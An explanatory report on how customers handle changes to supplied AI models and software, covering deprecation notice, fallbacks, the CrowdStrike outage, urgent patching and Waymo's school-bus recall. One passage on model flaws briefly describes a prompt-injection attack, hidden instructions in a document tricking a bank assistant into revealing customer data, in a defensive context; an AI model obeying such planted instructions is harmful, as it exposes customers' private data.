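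These notice periods aren't guaranteed. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* put the general notice period at six months or more, but the company gave 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the same right for security or compliance problems. On Bedrock, AWS applies OpenAI's notice period and exceptions to one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

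A model's retirement date can also depend on where the customer buys it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's own retirement date. It moved customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on that service before, so these customers could have tested it in advance only through another service.

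Sixty days is short for a careful release. A bank that spends two weeks on its regression suite, four on shadow mode and two on a canary release has used 56 days and has no time for a second attempt. The problem is worse for a medical device whose replacement model needs a new FDA submission. The FDA took more than four months to clear Fibresolve's change plan, so a device maker with 60 days' notice could lose the old model long before it was allowed to use the new one.

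The customer should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice at least as long as the customer's own release process, keep both versions available for a period, warn of changes to the model's weights or the software around it, and report known faults within a fixed number of hours. Large customers are more likely to get these terms. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements with a model's maker, but Microsoft doesn't grant extensions.

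Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. US banks have less specific direction. The 2026 model guidance excludes generative AI, so they have to rely on general advice about suppliers.

### After the old version has gone

Once the supplier retires the fixed version, the customer can't roll back to it. If the replacement is worse, the customer can change the model's instructions, restrict what it does, move to another supplier or work without a model. The customer should therefore switch well before the retirement date, while it can still return to the old version if the new one fails in use.

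After a supplier retires a model version, the customer also can't rerun old cases on it. If a patient complains in March about a letter that the model drafted in December, the hospital may have only its own records to consult. Before the retirement date, the hospital should run its whole regression suite and a random sample of recent inputs through the old version and keep the outputs. It can then check later versions for negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), but only on those inputs.

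When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions customers have built on it, so a lender's fine-tuned GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's remaining self-serve customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from eight days before that, so the lender can't wait for the shutdown before fine-tuning a replacement through the same service.

Suppliers sometimes delay retiring a model when users complain publicly, but a hospital can't base a safety plan on that. OpenAI (2026) brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users said they needed more time, then retired it there on 13 February 2026. A hospital that needs one version for years can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, on its own computers. The supplier can't retire that copy, but the hospital has to maintain the equipment and fix security flaws itself, and may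 have to accept a less capable model.

### A second supplier and a fallback

Buying the same model through a second platform protects against some faults. According to Anthropic, two of its three faults in 2025 didn't affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and the third, which misrouted requests, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform. A customer that could switch platforms would have avoided most of these problems. Switching platforms doesn't help if a new version of the model is itself worse, so the customer would then need a different model.

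That second model needs its own instructions and must pass the regression suite separately. It also needs regular use, because AWS may cut off a customer's access to a model awaiting retirement after 15 days of inactivity. A hospital that kept such a model only for emergencies might find that it no longer worked. A few test requests a day would prevent this and show whether the standby had changed.

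The last control is a way to work without any model. Microsoft recommends that customers keep a list of every model they use, with its version, retirement stage, fallback and owner. The fallback must not depend on the same supplier or on computers the supplier can disable.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The file contained no machine-learning model, but how it was distributed is relevant to anyone who depends on a supplier's updates.

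CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small content files that defined the suspicious behaviour Falcon looked for. These went to all customers at once, so even a hospital that had stayed two versions behind received the faulty file.

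The file made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20. Falcon read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The program that CrowdStrike used to check new files was also faulty. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's reasons for releasing the file: it had tested that type of content in March, it trusted the checking program, and earlier files had worked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to restart them in a repair mode, often one at a time, and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected program's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

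In Boston, the hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. Staff at several large banks couldn't log in to their work systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A hospital that kept its emergency forms only on its Windows computers would have lost access to them during the outage.

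CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send content files to a small canary group first, widen the release in steps and let customers choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company fixed the faulty memory check and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Customers of AI suppliers can have the same gap if they lock the model's version but not its safety screens, instructions or data files. They should ask the supplier to list everything it can change remotely and say which changes it stages.

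### When a security repair can't wait

Some updates are urgent because attackers may exploit a flaw before everyone has repaired it, and AI has made this more pressing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes urgent calls to repair flaws that AI tools had helped find in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. It also cites a Google report that attackers use AI to identify flaws by studying the patches that repair them. Customers who wait to install a patch therefore become easier to attack once the supplier has published it.

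Hurried patches can cause outages too. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP repairs, including at the National Security Agency. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also cover outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple in the same week, but the evidence that urgent patching caused those is much weaker. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had been deploying since the summer, so a slow rollout doesn't always prevent outages either.

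Staging a repair is usually worthwhile, so the main decision is how long the trial should last. Suppose a bank has a security patch with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing all its computers, at a cost of £5 million. Installing it everywhere at once has an expected cost of £25,000. If a four-hour trial on a few computers would reveal the crash but adds a 0.05% chance of a £20 million attack, the trial is worth doing, because its expected cost is only £10,000. At the same hourly risk, a week's trial would have an expected cost of £420,000. When attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes, even four hours may be too long, and the bank may do better to disconnect the vulnerable system while it tests the patch.

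A short trial works well for detecting crashes. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers so quickly that a canary group would probably have exposed it within minutes. But four hours is too short to tell whether a new model misses more tumours or turns down more sound borrowers than the old one. Suppliers should therefore release security repairs separately from changes to the model, and customers should require this in the contract.

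Sometimes the flaw is in the model itself. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that trick a bank's assistant into revealing customer data. The fix may be a retrained model, which needs the full set of tests. In the meantime, the bank can stop the assistant from reading outside documents, which blocks the attack without forcing an untested model on every customer.

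## A full case: the Waymo update and stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall is one of the best-documented regressions in driving software. In its recall report, which NHTSA published, the company identifies the release that introduced the fault, the change responsible and the dates of the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all its buses, which provide an outside record of what the cars did. The two records conflict in places, and in late 2026 investigators were still determining whether the repair had been adequate.

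### How the fault arose

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Two parts of the software combined to cause this. One predicts what other road users intend to do, and the other, an older feature, keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed the prediction method but kept the older feature. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

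An example with invented numbers shows how each part could pass its own tests. Suppose the older priority-vehicle feature moves the car whenever the predicted chance that a bus is about to pull out is above 50%. For a school bus with children boarding, the old prediction method puts that chance at 30% and the new one at 60%. Engineers test the new method on thousands of recorded road users and find it more accurate overall. It may also be more accurate for buses, since most stopped buses pull out soon. The priority-vehicle feature still passes its tests, because those tests use fixed predictions and nobody has changed its code. The fault appears only when the feature uses the new predictions next to a bus with its stop arm out.

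Waymo has not published its actual thresholds or the tests that the August release passed, so outsiders can't tell how the company missed the fault. Waymo's fix gave waiting for the bus priority over clearing the way. This should also protect against a wrong prediction from any later version, which restoring the old prediction method would not have done.

### From the release to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
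|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts; Waymo later identifies this as the first known event |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in the rate of such events, find the cause and write a repair |
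| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 29 October | The Austin school district writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages; the last of the 12 citations is from 14 November |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles and no collisions |

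Waymo says its own field monitoring found the first event, which did not lead to a citation. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an event in Atlanta, which also happened on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. Waymo's first event may be a different one, because the car in that event only slowed to 5 mph and the recall report doesn't name the city.

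Waymo said the Atlanta bus was blocking a driveway that the Waymo car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, that car may have failed for a different reason from the one in the recall.

The Field Safety Committee chose the repair one day after the district's letter. Engineers had already found the cause, so the letter can't have started the work, but the public record doesn't show whether it sped up the decision. In an email of 24 November, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board decided to file one eight days later, when every affected car had had the repair for two weeks.

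### Repairing forward, in stages

Waymo released a repair instead of going back to older software, and 18 days passed between the decision to release it and its installation on the last car. Restoring the software from before the 20 August release might have been faster, since Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. But the older software was at least ten weeks out of date by then, and restoring it would have removed every other improvement made since. Waymo does not say in its report whether it considered a rollback.

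Releasing the repair in stages reduced the risk of introducing a new fault across the whole fleet, but it left some cars with the known fault for longer. It also led to a dispute with Austin ISD, the city's school district. On 5 November, the first day of the installation, Waymo wrote to the district that certain software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). It counted five violations after Waymo's letter and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

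The last violation in the district's count was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the update, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Neither side has published which version each car was running. Waymo could have avoided some of the confusion by telling the district when the last car in Austin would be updated.

The district's total by then was 19 violations, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. The district counted from 19 August, the first day of school, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, while Waymo's citations began on 25 September. NewsNation's review of the videos also suggests more than one kind of failure. Some cars stopped briefly and then went around the bus, which fits the recall. Others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms and braked abruptly before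 the second, which looks more like late recognition.

### What each release stage could have shown

No federal regulator had to approve the August release. A paperwork review would probably have missed the fault anyway, because the update added no function that would have drawn a reviewer's attention to school buses.

The comparison on stored data was probably Waymo's best chance to catch the error. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so its recordings must have included many stopped school buses. Engineers could have replayed those encounters through both versions and listed every case where the old version waited and the new one set off. Replay becomes unreliable after the two versions act differently, but that wouldn't matter here because the first movement is already the error. However, a change to prediction affects nearly everything the car does, so someone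 would have had to think of checking school buses in particular. A fixed set of must-pass cases solves this problem because engineers run it on every release, whatever has changed.

Average scores would have been much less useful. The fault caused no collisions on the road, so a predicted collision rate might not have changed noticeably. Waymo's grouped scores for traffic-law scenarios could also have hidden a few failures at school buses.

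Shadow mode also suits this fault, because the hidden version would have produced a plan to move while the real car stood still. But Austin's schools opened the day before the release date, so a shadow run there that ended before the release would have taken place mostly in the summer holidays. Waymo hasn't said whether it did a shadow run, or where.

We also don't know what the canary stage could have found. About four weeks passed between the release date and the broad deployment, which suggests that fewer cars had the new version at first. Waymo gives no numbers or cities for that period, so outsiders can't tell whether those cars met many school buses. They may have met few, or the fault may have been too rare to show up. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate in February 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, CBS News reported. As an illustration,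 if the fleet met 3,000 a week and the new version failed in one of every 1,000, a first group of 5% of the cars would more likely than not get through four weeks without a failure. The whole fleet would fail about three times a week, so the overall pattern would be much like the real one.

Even a failure in the first group might not have been noticed. Waymo's engineers investigated an *increase* in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, which implies that earlier versions sometimes did it too. One more case would then have looked normal unless Waymo counted cases separately for the old and new versions.

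Monitoring revealed the problem after the release had widened, but 38 days passed between the first known event and the decision to release a repair. Waymo could have set a stopping rule in advance, such as pausing the release if two cars on the new version passed an extended stop arm. The events of 22 and 25 September would have met that condition within days of the broad deployment. But the rule would have worked only if staff reviewed such events almost immediately, and Waymo did not connect the first event with the fault until later.

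### Violations after the repair

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the repair, another of its cars passed a stopped Austin school bus. Wayne Sneed, the school district's police chief, said this showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By mid-January the district's count of illegal passes had risen from 19 to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

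Waymo said its performance had materially improved since the update. The district's numbers are consistent with that but too small to prove it. Before the repair, the district had recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week. If there were about five weeks of school between the repair and mid-January, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, so the drop to five could easily be chance.

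The best-documented of these later cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them before the car sent the query.

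The November repair was meant to stop the car from moving off to clear the way for another vehicle, so it probably could not have prevented this incident. Rolling back the driving software probably wouldn't have helped either. The remote assistants are part of the system that Waymo releases, and tests that cover only the software will miss their mistakes. Waymo could require a second person to confirm that a car may pass a bus, or have the car keep waiting when its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

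A third problem may be that the software sometimes failed to recognise the buses' warning lights. Waymo has not confirmed this, but the company and the district have collected data together on how the lights look in different conditions, which suggests it. A repair that correctly ranks waiting above clearing the way does nothing if the car doesn't detect the flashing lights.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding.

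### The comparison with human drivers

Peña has said Waymo is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company also says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes written testimony in which Peña said the cars have 10 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers covering the same distance in the same conditions.

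Those crash figures cover all driving, so they don't measure how often the cars pass stopped buses. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo claims only to have "invested" in outperforming human drivers around school buses, not to have done so. He considers Waymo's record there far worse than that of human drivers.

From August to late November 2025, Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its stopped buses, and its cameras caught Waymo's cars 19 times, or about once for every 350 citations. By this rough measure, Waymo's cars did better than the average driver if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and worse if they made up less, but nobody has published that share.

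The answer matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road during school hours. Whether the August update was a regression depends instead on how it compares with Waymo's previous version, and by the company's own account it was worse at this task. The Safety Board nevertheless looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient.

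The restriction would have prevented the violations whatever their cause, because it depended only on the time of day. But it would also have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who pass school buses too. If Waymo is right about pedestrian injuries, the restriction could have done more harm than good. Keeping the cars off streets with school-bus stops at pick-up times might have been a reasonable compromise. The district knows where its buses stop, so Waymo could have marked those streets on its map.

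### What investigators had concluded by late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had found happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. The agency will also look into what caused them, and it could ask for a new or wider recall.

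The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The real numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even a large fall in the rate might not satisfy NHTSA if the remaining incidents were caused by the same defect that led to the recall.

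Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period included the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known event.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for the information it would need to settle much of this. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the day after Waymo decided on the recall, asks how many stopped school buses each car has encountered, which software version it was running in each incident and whether Waymo withdrew the earlier versions. With those answers, the agency can calculate each version's failure rate per stopped bus. The request also covers Waymo's tests and the role of remote assistants. The public has not seen enough of the answers to do the same calculation.

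The NTSB had not determined a probable cause either. It investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations but cannot order a recall. It opened its investigation in January 2026. Koopman predicted then, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.
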